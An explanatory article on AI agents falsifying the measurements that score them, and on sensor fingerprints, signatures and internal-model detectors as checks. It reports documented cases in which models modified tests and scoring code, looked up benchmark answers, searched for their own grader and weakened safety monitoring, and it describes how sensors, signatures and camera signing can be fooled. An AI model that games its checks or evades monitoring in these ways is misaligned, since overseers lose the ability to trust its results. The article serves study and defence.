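# Physical fingerprints of sensors as a check on AI agents that falsify their own observations

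## What is a measurement channel, and where can it be falsified?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction. The people who train and deploy agents seldom observe the results directly. They look at measurements, such as a temperature, a water level or a count of parcels, and the agent's score comes from those numbers. An agent can therefore get a good score either by achieving the result or by making the measurements show a good result that did not occur. The second is called measurement tampering, and training on the score may reward it when it takes less effort than the task.

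One idea for catching falsified observations is to check the sensor's physical fingerprint, a measurable trait that comes from manufacturing variation and distinguishes a device from others of the same model. No two sensors or radios are exactly alike, and their small differences leave traces in the signals they produce. If a forger cannot easily copy the fingerprint, a checker might use it to decide whether a number came from the genuine sensor. How useful this check is depends on where the falsification happened.

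The measurement channel is the path from an event in the world, through the sensor, electronics and data link, to the stored or scored number. Engineers call most of this path a measuring chain. JCGM's *measuring chain*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, covers a "single path of the signal from a sensor to an output element". Electropedia's *measuring chain* (2001), from the electrical engineers' dictionary, allows the last element to be a recording or storage device, so the chain can include a database. The measurement channel also includes the event in front of the sensor and the final score, neither of which a sensor's fingerprint covers.

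### One reading from a water tank

Suppose an agent runs a small water tank by opening and closing an inlet valve and switching an outlet pump on and off. It scores well when the water level stays near a target. An ultrasonic sensor on the lid measures the level and sends its readings by radio. The plumbing copies the first stage of a water treatment testbed that *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) uses to explain the security of cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery under computer control. The agent replaces the testbed's industrial controller.

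A reading begins when the sensor emits a pulse of ultrasound, which reflects off the water surface and returns after a time *t*. If sound travels at speed *c*, the distance to the water is *ct*/2, and the water level is the sensor's height above the tank floor minus that distance. Ahmed and Zhou give the speed of sound in air as 331.45 metres per second at 0 °C, plus about 0.607 metres per second for every degree above that. At 20 °C, an echo that takes 5.82 milliseconds therefore means the water is one metre below the sensor. If the sensor is two metres above the tank floor, the level is one metre.

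The echo shakes a piece of piezoelectric ceramic, which produces a voltage when it vibrates. The ceramic is the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. The voltage is faint and noisy, so an amplifier strengthens it and filters reduce the noise. An analog-to-digital converter then turns the continuous voltage into a series of numbers. A small processor finds the echo in those numbers, computes the level and attaches the time. The radio transmits the result, and a receiver passes it to a database. A scoring program reads the database and calculates, for example, how many minutes of the day the level stayed within five centimetres of the target.

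### Where the reading can go false

Four kinds of evidence might expose a false reading. Sensor noise is the small scatter that remains in the readings when the measured quantity is constant, and its statistics vary from sensor to sensor. An RF fingerprint is a physical fingerprint in the radio signal that a device transmits. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose random microscopic structure responds repeatably to physical stimuli and is designed to be infeasible to copy. A digital signature is a number that the sensor's processor computes from the message and a secret key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Unlike the other three, it is not a physical trait.

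| Step | What falsification would mean there | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Water surface | A false situation in front of a genuine, working sensor | None of the four; an independent measurement might |
| Transducer | A foreign sound that passes for the echo, or a substitute sensor | Sensor noise |
| Amplifier and filters | Interference that adds to the voltage | Sensor noise, if the interference disturbs it |
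| Analog-to-digital converter | Interference that comes out as plausible numbers | Sensor noise, on the same condition |
| Processor | Altered software that reports a level of its own | Sensor noise, if the invented values lack it |
| Radio link | Another transmitter in the sensor's place, or a message that changes on the way | RF fingerprint for the transmitter, PUF for the device behind it, signature for the message |
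| Database | Edited or invented records | Signature, if the database stores it with each reading |
| Score | A scoring program that ignores or misreads honest records | None of the four |

The stages before the converter are the hardest to protect by ordinary means. *Sensor Security* (Barua et al., 2022) shows why with a simple equation. When a physical input *S* reaches the transducer, the output is *k·f*(*S*), where *k* is a constant and *f* depends on the type of sensor. If an attacker adds a false input *S′*, the output becomes *k·f*(*S* + *S′*). The electronics receive only this combined result and cannot separate the real input from the false one, and the controller acts on it. A strong enough input can also drive the electronics to the limit of their power supply, where the output goes flat and the true value cannot be recovered.

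According to *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019), a converter working outside its intended range can also turn high-frequency interference into what looks like a meaningful, slowly changing signal. Cryptography applies only after conversion. It has largely solved secure communication between digital devices, but according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself" or the analog connection between a sensor and its microcontroller.

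Sensor noise arises in this part of the measurement channel. *NoiSense* (2017), a fingerprinting method by Ahmed and Zhou, extends to the case where a forger plays sound at an ultrasonic sensor. The foreign sound adds energy around the transducer, which changes the noise and moves the signal-to-noise ratio away from its normal value. The paper presents this as a theorem with a proof. The guarantee is limited because it assumes that the attack shifts the noise floor, and a detector still has to distinguish that shift from the effects of sloshing water or a change in the weather.

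From the processor onwards, a falsifier can change a reading using software alone. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, describes how an attacker who reaches a chip's software storage or update interface may install malicious firmware that survives a restart. A processor running that firmware can sign a false level as if it were true. A physical unclonable function (PUF) inside the same chip would still give the right answers, because the chip's hardware is unchanged.

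A cryptographic signature would settle most doubts about whether data was altered on the radio link, if the sensor has enough computing power to produce one. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, argue that conventional cryptographic authentication usually requires too much computation for cheap connected devices, which is a main reason for interest in RF fingerprints. But an agent with permission to write to the database can falsify readings there without touching the radio link. The last rows of the table may well be the easiest for a software agent to reach, and the sensor's physical traits are least useful there.

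### Three questions about the same number

For the tank, "authentic" sensor data has three separate properties: identity, meaning the device is the right one; integrity, meaning the data is what that device produced; and truth, meaning the data correctly describes the world.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) draws similar distinctions. It defines data origin authentication, which addresses identity, as corroboration that data comes from its claimed source. Data integrity means that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authority. The nearest entry to truth is "correctness integrity", the property that the information behind the data is accurate and consistent, though Shirey adds that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined. Identity and integrity also depend on each other. If a message has changed on the way, checking its origin no longer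 establishes anything about what arrived.

Each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the genuine sensor reports 0.60 metres and someone changes the record to 1.00. If the water has meanwhile risen to one metre, the sensor is the right one and the stored number is true, but the sensor did not produce that number. Or suppose a technician replaces the sensor with another of the same model without telling anyone. The readings may be accurate and arrive unaltered, but they come from the wrong device.

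In the remaining case, the right sensor sends an unaltered reading, but the reading is wrong about the tank. This can happen without an attacker. Ahmed and Zhou note that a tank wall can reflect the pulse before the water does, so that the echo returns too early. Barua and colleagues give a deliberate example with a pressure sensor. Someone switches the heating and ventilation on or off, which changes the pressure in the room, and the sensor correctly measures the changed pressure. This is a staged scene, a false situation placed in front of a genuine, working sensor. Barua and colleagues exclude such cases from their survey, which covers only false signals injected into the sensor itself.

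To test truth, a checker needs some other line of evidence about the tank. Ahmed and Zhou use the conservation of water. If *h* is the level, *A* the area of the tank's base, and *Q*in and *Q*out the flows in and out, then

d*h*/d*t* = (*Q*in − *Q*out) / *A*.

In a tank with a base of two square metres, an inflow of one cubic metre an hour and the pump off, the level must rise by half a metre an hour. If the sensor shows it rising by a metre an hour, something is wrong with the level sensor, the flow figure or the tank. This check needs no fingerprint, and it can catch a false reading that would pass even a perfect fingerprint check. But the flow figures also arrive through measurement channels, and Ahmed and Zhou concede that methods of this type fail when every sensor and actuator is under attack.

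### How a check works, and how it errs

Every fingerprint check begins with enrolment, which means recording the device's fingerprint under trusted conditions. The tank's owner might do this on the day of installation, while the water is still and before the agent controls anything. Later a verifier, the person or system that decides whether to accept the data as genuine, compares new readings with the enrolled record. The two never match exactly, so the verifier needs a threshold for how much difference to tolerate.

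At any threshold, the verifier can accept a forged source as the tank's sensor (a false acceptance) or reject the genuine sensor (a false rejection). A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, which can be a serious burden. A verifier that checks the tank once a minute and wrongly rejects one per cent of genuine readings will raise about 14 false alarms a day, and the owner will soon stop looking at them. The false acceptance rate needs even more care, because it covers only the forgeries that somebody tried. A verifier that can tell the tank's sensor from nineteen honest sensors of the same model may still accept a device built to imitate it.

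A genuine sensor's fingerprint can also drift, meaning that it changes over time or with temperature, ageing, placement or receiver. In the tank, heat can affect both the reading and the fingerprint. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a sensor that assumes 20 °C on a 30 °C day, with the water one metre below it, will put the level about 1.7 centimetres too high. Heat also alters the ceramic and the electrical noise within it, which may change the fingerprint. A verifier can widen its threshold to allow for this, but a wider threshold makes forgery easier.

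Replay means resending a genuine signal or reading recorded earlier. Someone could store a day of good readings from the tank and present them on a day when it stands empty. The old readings contain the sensor's own noise, and a signature on them remains valid. Shirey's entry on data origin authentication allows for this, since the data may have originated at any time in the past. Stuxnet, the malware that investigators found in 2010 after it had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, replayed sensor and network data while it destroyed centrifuges, as Ahmed and Zhou recount. The usual remedy is a challenge-and-response check. The verifier chooses a fresh stimulus, the challenge, and accepts only the response that the genuine object should give to it, so an old response no longer works.

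### Hardware checks among other safeguards

Feng and colleagues' survey shows that such checks are a small part of protecting a whole AI system. It divides a robot into four layers: physical interaction, system software and the middleware that passes messages between programs, algorithms and decisions, and cloud and data. The tank's sensor and radio would belong to the physical layer, the agent to the algorithm layer, and a cloud-hosted database to the data layer. For the physical layer, the survey lists six groups of protection: secure start-up with isolated computing, device authentication, redundant sensors, emergency stops, monitoring of power, heat and vibration, and control of the supply chain. Feng and colleagues place PUFs under device authentication and warn that identifying a device does not establish that its software is intact. To guard against sensor deception, they recommend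 sensor authentication only in combination with redundant sensors, consistency checks between different types of sensor, and a filter that stops unsafe commands before the machine carries them out.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers under perception, cognition, planning, action and agentic systems, with no separate category for hardware. It treats false sensor signals as a problem of perception and groups them by sense, so an attack on a microphone appears beside other attacks on hearing. This arrangement is useful for studying how a robot comes to misjudge its surroundings, but less useful for finding out whether a reading came from the tank's own sensor.

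In Feng and colleagues' account of deceived sensors, the agent is the victim of an outsider who corrupts its input, causing it to act on false information about the world. They discuss reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, but they place it under planning rather than sensing. None of the six attack chains in their table of countermeasures begins with an agent that falsifies its own readings, as the agent at the tank might.

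## Do AI agents tamper with measurements, and would harder sensors help?

AI models tamper with the measurements used to score them, and several organisations documented cases in 2025 and 2026. These cases occurred in software, after the sensor, and involved test files, scoring programs, stored answers and monitoring tools.

### Changed tests and borrowed answers

NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected the cases known by November 2025. The clearest came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In January 2025 its researchers saw models raise their scores on programming and AI research tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Some models got access to the answer the evaluators used to check their work. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers with a search tool. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the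 website that hosts many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. Users also found that agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks them to fix bugs in real programs, had searched a project's version history for information about its later state.

Only the changes to tests and scoring code are strictly measurement tampering, because they make it look as if a good result occurred when it didn't. An agent that looks up an answer submits a correct one, but this doesn't show that it could have worked the answer out. NIST counts both as cheating. Its definition depends on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model understood that it was doing anything wrong. That is sensible for judging a test, but it makes the cases weaker evidence about what models are trying to do.

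Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic measured how often language models cheat by building impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The models probably cheat less often in everyday use, because honest work gained nothing on these tasks, but that doesn't explain as well why cheating rose with capability.

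*New website*, a post on a cryptography blog, recounts how agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems found a way onto the open internet in spring 2026. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark instead of solving it honestly, and they searched the company's internal messages for their own grader. That October, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring around them.

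A fingerprint check would have caught none of this, just as it would miss an edit to the water tank's database. Even the well-known robot hand that fooled a camera didn't alter the camera. These evaluations don't show that agents prefer to tamper with software, because the agents had tools for writing code and using the internet and little else.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

One can look for signs of tampering inside the AI instead of protecting the equipment. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early experimental attempt at this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They reasoned that to predict measurements accurately, including tampered ones, a model may have to work out what really happened. If so, its internal activity should differ between real successes and faked ones.

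Each example in their four datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detector learns from a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and from a larger untrusted set, where some examples contain tampering and nobody has marked which. It never sees the true outcomes in the untrusted set. This split imitates the training of an AI that first copies human demonstrations, which people understand, and then learns from rewards, which may make its behaviour hard to follow.

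| Dataset | Measurements | What happens in a fake positive | Score for predicting that all measurements are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks in a short Python program: shine, hardness and printed description of a list's contents | The program removes the diamond from the list, but all three checks still indicate one | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions, as GPT-4 predicts it | An AI in the story misses its profit target and deceives the auditor | 0.91 |
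| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The rule under study does not apply, but other rewriting rules add similar features | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each of its tests | The program is wrong and passes them all | 0.80 |

The function dataset has the simplest fake positive. A program is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first one. Its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it passes both.

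The score in the last column is an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These figures show only how well the models predicted the measurements, which was the starting point. Roger and colleagues graded the detectors with the same kind of score on a harder task, ranking real positives above fake ones.

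Their best method on most of the datasets uses failed attempts at tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras watching a diamond, the videos conflict, which is evidence of tampering. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. They then apply the probe to cases where every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering produces internal activity similar to that of failed tampering.

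This worked better on some datasets than on others. On the diamond data, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines, but Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes. According to their results section none of the four did, and according to their summary table all four did. On the stories and the text properties, the probe for failed tampering did best but was still much worse than the probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. A program can fail some of its tests because of an innocent mistake, so conflicting measurements are poor evidence of tampering there.

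In these experiments, the researchers put the discrepancies into fixed datasets themselves, so no AI tampered with the measurements or tried to evade the detector. The models that predicted the measurements were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The benchmark is best read as a first sketch of the problem, and its scores give little idea of how well such a detector would work against an agent of 2026.

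The researchers' companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes the probe as probably useful in practice but not robust. It also gives the example of an AI that runs a power plant and might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it, or hack the electricity meters. The researchers argue that with several good measurements and a working detector, people could train the AI to do neither. A reader who later reviewed the post doubted this, arguing that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks. The reader was also disappointed that other researchers had hardly used the benchmark, and counted two citations.

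Later in 2023 the Redwood researchers still thought tampering detection was promising. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* they judged work on it more likely to succeed than work on the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weak one, though less valuable because it is narrower. Interest seems to have faded afterwards. In *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, Daniels-Koch asked Redwood to explain why it had stopped working on this and related ideas. He also struggled to see when tampering detection would reduce the largest risks, since it is unclear whether human feedback counts as a robust measurement. A reply in the same thread suggested a use for it, in which a person checks an AI's predictions of many future measurements for inconsistencies before allowing an action. This could expose harm that the measurements would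 normally register but that the AI could cover up. It would miss harm that appears only after the period the predictions cover.

### Making tampering harder than the task

Redwood's detector needs a usable difference inside the model between real and faked success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theoretical work inspired the benchmark, has considered what to do if there is none. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts with an AI that predicts the measurements that would follow from many possible actions, then picks an action whose predicted measurements look good. If corrupting the sensors is easier than doing the task, the AI may well pick an action that corrupts them. Gradually improving the sensors could delay this without preventing it. The system would then work well for a long time before failing abruptly and catastrophically.

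A predictor might forecast good readings after both honest work and tampering, yet contain nothing that tells the two apart. Prime numbers illustrate how this could happen. The Fermat test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for a prime with some rare extra property might end up with a Carmichael number and never notice.

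Better tests for primes exist, and ARC knew of no case in which telling two such mechanisms apart is truly infeasible. But it put the chance of a general result strong enough to rule out sensor tampering at about 20 per cent. Hardening the sensors is one of its fallbacks.

In the more ambitious version, tampering has to be harder than the intended task. People would install many redundant sensors, study how those sensors fail, and have testers attack them. For the tank, let *c* be the effort the agent needs for the easiest successful falsification, and *w* the effort it needs to keep the water on target. ARC's condition is *c* > *w*. A PUF in the sensor raises *c* only if the sensor was the easiest point to attack, because *c* is the minimum over every possible route. The value of *w* also varies. When the pump breaks, no amount of honest work will keep the level on target, and the agent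 is in the same position as the models that faced impossible benchmarks.

ARC sees some reasons for hope. Humans today could hardly rebel successfully without leaving a trace, and well-designed sensors might put an AI in a similar position. The defenders would also have AI systems to help them build sensors and find their weaknesses. It may be enough to examine the record of an action afterwards and reject the action if anything looks avoidably odd, without detecting every attack as it happens. Physical fingerprints suit this very conservative standard because they can supply one more oddity to look for. Many of the frightening plans also require the AI to create another agent to do the tampering, which supervisors can watch for.

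One of ARC's two fears concerns what counts as a sensor reading. If it means whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, an AI that gains control of the data centre can rewrite the readings and erase the evidence. The Redwood researchers faced the same difficulty and wrote "measurement" instead of "sensor", because Paul Christiano, who contributed ideas to their work, suggested that "sensor" gives people too narrow a view of the problem. The documented cases support his view, since agents targeted graders and stored answers.

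ARC also fears a world in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical force prevents them. Such a world would be unstable, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock could give them the chance. ARC calls this a vague unease that careful analysis might dispel. The worry still seems fair, because a fingerprint check doesn't make an agent less inclined to falsify its readings, and an agent that fails today may succeed after the next upgrade.

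The more modest version of hardening requires only that nobody can tamper with the sensors by accident. ARC separates the predictor, which forecasts what an action will lead to, from the proposer, which suggests actions. Random actions would almost never defeat a well-hardened sensor, so a predictor that cannot recognise tampering does no harm by itself. The danger comes from a proposer that steers towards tampering, and this steering might leave a detectable difference inside the proposer. ARC regards the claim that steering is detectable as the main gap in the argument, since a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing honest ones from dishonest ones. A proposer could also always suggest the simple action of building another agent to do the tampering. ARC answers that this other agent would still have to tamper deliberately, which leaves something to detect.

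Physical fingerprints fit the modest version better. An agent exploring at random could stumble on a change to the database that improves its score, but it is very unlikely to stumble on a signal that reproduces a particular sensor's noise, unless it replays that sensor's earlier recordings.

### A secret inside the diamond

The guarded diamond in Redwood's dataset comes from an ARC thought experiment about a vault under camera surveillance. A commenter on ARC's post proposed a way to harden that camera. In the proposal, the diamond contains a tiny security tag that draws power from incoming light and holds a cryptographic secret. A laser sends the tag a continuous series of challenges, and a high-speed camera records its answers. Each answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag holds the secret without revealing it. To fake the video, an AI would need to obtain the secret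 or control of the link to the tag in the instant between two frames. The commenter conceded that this is physically possible but thought a designer could make it extremely hard, and was unsure whether the idea extends beyond a diamond in a vault.

The person who replied was more optimistic about the cryptography than about the diamond. They thought tamper-proof hardware that destroys its own secret as soon as a sensor detects tampering could quite plausibly protect sensors, even against attackers far more capable than any human. Such hardware would help greatly against a model that tried to intercept signals on their way into the data centre. But they considered the tagging step the weak point, because the hardware can destroy its secret only if some sensor has detected the tampering.

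Another difficulty with tagging is that the proof shows only that the tag is answering. It shows that the diamond is there only if nobody can separate the tag from the diamond. At the tank, a PUF inside the level sensor could prove that the sensor is answering, but the water has no tag.

### Sensors with proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to replace this kind of judgement with mathematics. They argue that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably meet a written specification, since no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. One of the open problems they list is how to create "provably valid sensors". They note that much of hardware security depends on sensors that detect an intruder or a modified part. An attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video, so they suggest comparing several sensors and call for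 a formal framework to quantify how reliable the resulting information is. The eventual goal is extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, backed by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs.

Tamper detection is a neighbouring problem on the list. A device could carry sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise rule would determine when it warns other devices and when it erases its keys. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that such a device detects every physically possible attack. They admit that self-destruction has a drawback, because anyone who can trigger it can disable the device.

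This is a research agenda and includes no sensor design or test of a sensor against an AI agent. Finding the proofs may be the easier part, since Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do that. A proof about a sensor applies to a mathematical model of the sensor, and they list bounding the errors of such models as a separate open problem. For the tank, the model would have to cover the ceramic, the amplifier, the converter and every sound or radio wave that could reach them. The proof would not cover an attack that the model left out. The plan also has the problem raised in the reply about the diamond, because the tamper detector that guards the sensor is made of more sensors, which also need guarding.

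## What does a digital signature on sensor data leave unprotected?

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message hasn't changed since somebody signed it with a particular key. It doesn't show how a sensor reading got into the message or who held the key. At the water tank, the earliest practical place to sign a level reading is in the sensor's processor, after the analog-to-digital converter.

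### How a sensor signs a reading

The processor writes a message containing the sensor's name, the level, the time and a counter that goes up by one with each reading. It then runs the message through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a message of any length into a short number. Changing 0.60 metres to 1.00 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second message with the same hash. The processor combines the hash with its private key, a secret number that only the sensor should hold, to produce the signature. The verifier recomputes the hash from the received message, then uses the matching public key to test whether the signature fits it.

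RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows why a signature can be easy to check but hard to forge. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. The verifier cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger who knows only the public key needs the 7, and can easily work it out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. But no published method can factor a well-chosen 617-digit number, a common size in practice.

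Because an old signature stays valid, the verifier also checks each message's counter number and timestamp. It rejects a message if the number has been used before or the timestamp is too old, and a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing. These checks stop simple replay of old messages as long as the verifier records the numbers and the counter keeps its value through a restart. The timestamp check also depends on the accuracy of the sensor's clock.

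### Two states and one seismometer

This problem arose in nuclear treaty monitoring decades before it arose with AI agents. Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, trace it to the seismometers that one country, the monitor, places in another, the host, to detect underground nuclear tests. The monitor wants all the data, unaltered, while the host wants to be sure that the instruments send only seismic data.

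In the early 1970s, Sandia compromised by building a device that attached a code to the data, computed with a secret key. The host country could read the data before it left the country, but couldn't check the code without the key. With the key, it could have changed the data and computed a matching code. Public-key cryptography solved this problem because a host with only the public key can check a signature but can't produce one. It also allowed either country to convince a third party that the other had broken the treaty.

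Gustavus Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, asked how two states that expect each other to cheat could both trust one data acquisition system. He proposed chaining two or more authentication channels so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. None of the data has to be secret, and forging a record undetected would require all the participants to collude. Simmons considered the technical problem solved.

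Simmons's solution depends on his assumptions. He started from an existing data acquisition system and assumed that any deception would involve forging, modifying or resending the data. Campbell and colleagues make similar assumptions in their general model of remote monitoring, where attackers can reach the communication lines but not the sensor, the server or the user. An agent that can write to the tank's database is outside that model. Their work does fit the agent unusually well in another respect, because they generally expect the adversary to be a legitimate user of the system rather than an intruder.

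The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needed a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and Sandia's researchers advised on how to protect its data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public-key authentication at every critical station. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also recommends signing the commands sent to stations and protecting the sensors from tampering. It notes that the participants had yet to agree on a threat model, which describes the expected attacker and what that attacker could do. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a 1999 demonstration in which Sandia signed data at a station that measures airborne radioactivity. A data centre verified the messages and changed the station's keys by remote command.

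Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the later arrangement. A security token at the station generates the keys, and the international data centre does not use data whose signature fails verification to detect events. The equipment is kept in a locked vault or cabinet with an intrusion switch, and the switch's status is sent with the data. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. A real explosion should normally show up at more than one station, so this comparison helps test whether a signal came from a real event, which a signature cannot do.

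Stations in the CTBTO's International Monitoring System (IMS) still sign their data. *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a CTBTO course announced for April 2026, covers installing certificates in several models of digitizer, the unit that converts a seismometer's voltage into numbers. A signature made in the digitizer doesn't protect the seismometer or the cable between the two.

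### Checking the instrument itself

Arms-control specialists therefore treat the equipment as a separate problem. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, considered instruments that measure used reactor fuel under water, often with no inspector present. He judged cryptographic authentication perhaps necessary but "by no means sufficient". An inspector must also know which fuel assembly is in front of the instrument, whether it is intact, where it sits, and whether anything nearby is adding to or blocking its radiation. The inspector also needs to know the state of the submerged detector, its cable and its electronics, and the timing of it all. A signature protects only the last item on Baldwin's list, the reported data stream.

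The word "authentication" partly obscures this difference because it has been used in two senses. Kouzes and Fuller (2001) explain in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* that the International Atomic Energy Agency typically used it to mean checking that data is valid, while American specialists used it to mean gaining confidence that the reported information reflects the true state of the item. The American meaning is much closer to what the tank's owner wants to know.

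Kouzes and Fuller considered a Russian store for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. The host would supply the measuring equipment, and inspectors would see only a red or green light, to protect the host's secrets. Kouzes and Fuller feared a hidden switch, a covert feature that makes the equipment pass material it should fail. Ordinary tests with known radiation sources can't rule one out, because the feature may stay dormant until something triggers it. They recommended simple parts, complete documentation, seals and video surveillance. They thought random selection was perhaps the most powerful tool. Inspectors would randomly choose some modules for use and take others away to examine in private, so a host that tampered with any module would risk having it opened.

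Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, tried a challenge-and-response test on a whole radiation detector, from the crystal to the analysis software. The inspector measures a caesium source 100 times, with random settings for the detector and, in one of the experiments, for the computer's clock as well. After the host has had the equipment, the inspector repeats the same secret sequence and compares each pair of energy spectra. If *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the counts in channel *j* before and after, and *J* is the number of channels, the difference is

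χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ).

The researchers assumed a host with the resources of a state, full access to the hardware and software, and the ability to defeat most seals, locks and passwords. They wrote two tampering programs. The first inflated the counts by 10 per cent during the hour of the inspection, to hide missing material. With this program running, 38 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while the untampered detector always stayed below it. Chance alone gives a value near 1. The second program adjusted the total count towards the expected figure, and 70 of 100 comparisons raised the alarm. That test needed a threshold of 4, probably because the detector had drifted more, and the untampered detector still seems to have caused one false alarm as it started up.

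The results are encouraging, but the test can catch only tampering that it triggers. Vavrek and colleagues point out that software that activates only for weapons-grade material would never respond to caesium, and they still call authentication an open problem in arms control.

Their test also needs a record from before the host had the detector. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, replaced that record with measurements from a second, trusted detector. Differences between healthy detectors alone raised χ²/ν to between about 3 and 15 in most comparisons. The researchers could still see the tampering when they plotted the values against one of the settings, but this time it duplicated about half of all counts, which is much cruder than duplicating 10 per cent. The manufacturing variation that interferes with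 this method is the evidence that a physical fingerprint relies on.

### Cameras that sign photographs

Some cameras now sign their pictures under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera holds a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to its owner. Nikon added signing to its Z6III with firmware version 2.00, hoping to protect people and businesses from falsified images.

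In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer, showed that a Nikon Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), he used two Z6IIIs and enabled signing on only one. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which can build a new picture on an existing one. It let the signing camera put a valid signature on an image from the other. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, unlike a photograph of a screen, which at least records light that reached the camera.

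Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped users from installing new certificates. It later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued so far, and kept the service paused while it worked on a fix, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if verification sites check for it, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other sites still accepted the falsified images.

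The camera's software passed an image from elsewhere to the signing step, which produced a mathematically correct signature, so Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography. An agent that controlled the tank sensor's software could do the same without seeing the key.

### Stolen keys and weak mathematics

False input before signing is probably the most serious gap when an agent already works inside the system. A signature also fails if someone steals the private key, because the thief can then sign any reading and the verifier can't tell it from the sensor's own. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, stresses that authentication requires a trusted way to generate and distribute keys. Draelos proposed dividing that trust among several parties. The test-ban network's tokens create the key at the station, so nobody has to carry it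 there, and some devices derive a key from a PUF instead of storing one. These measures make theft harder. If a key is stolen anyway, the owner can revoke the certificate only after noticing the theft.

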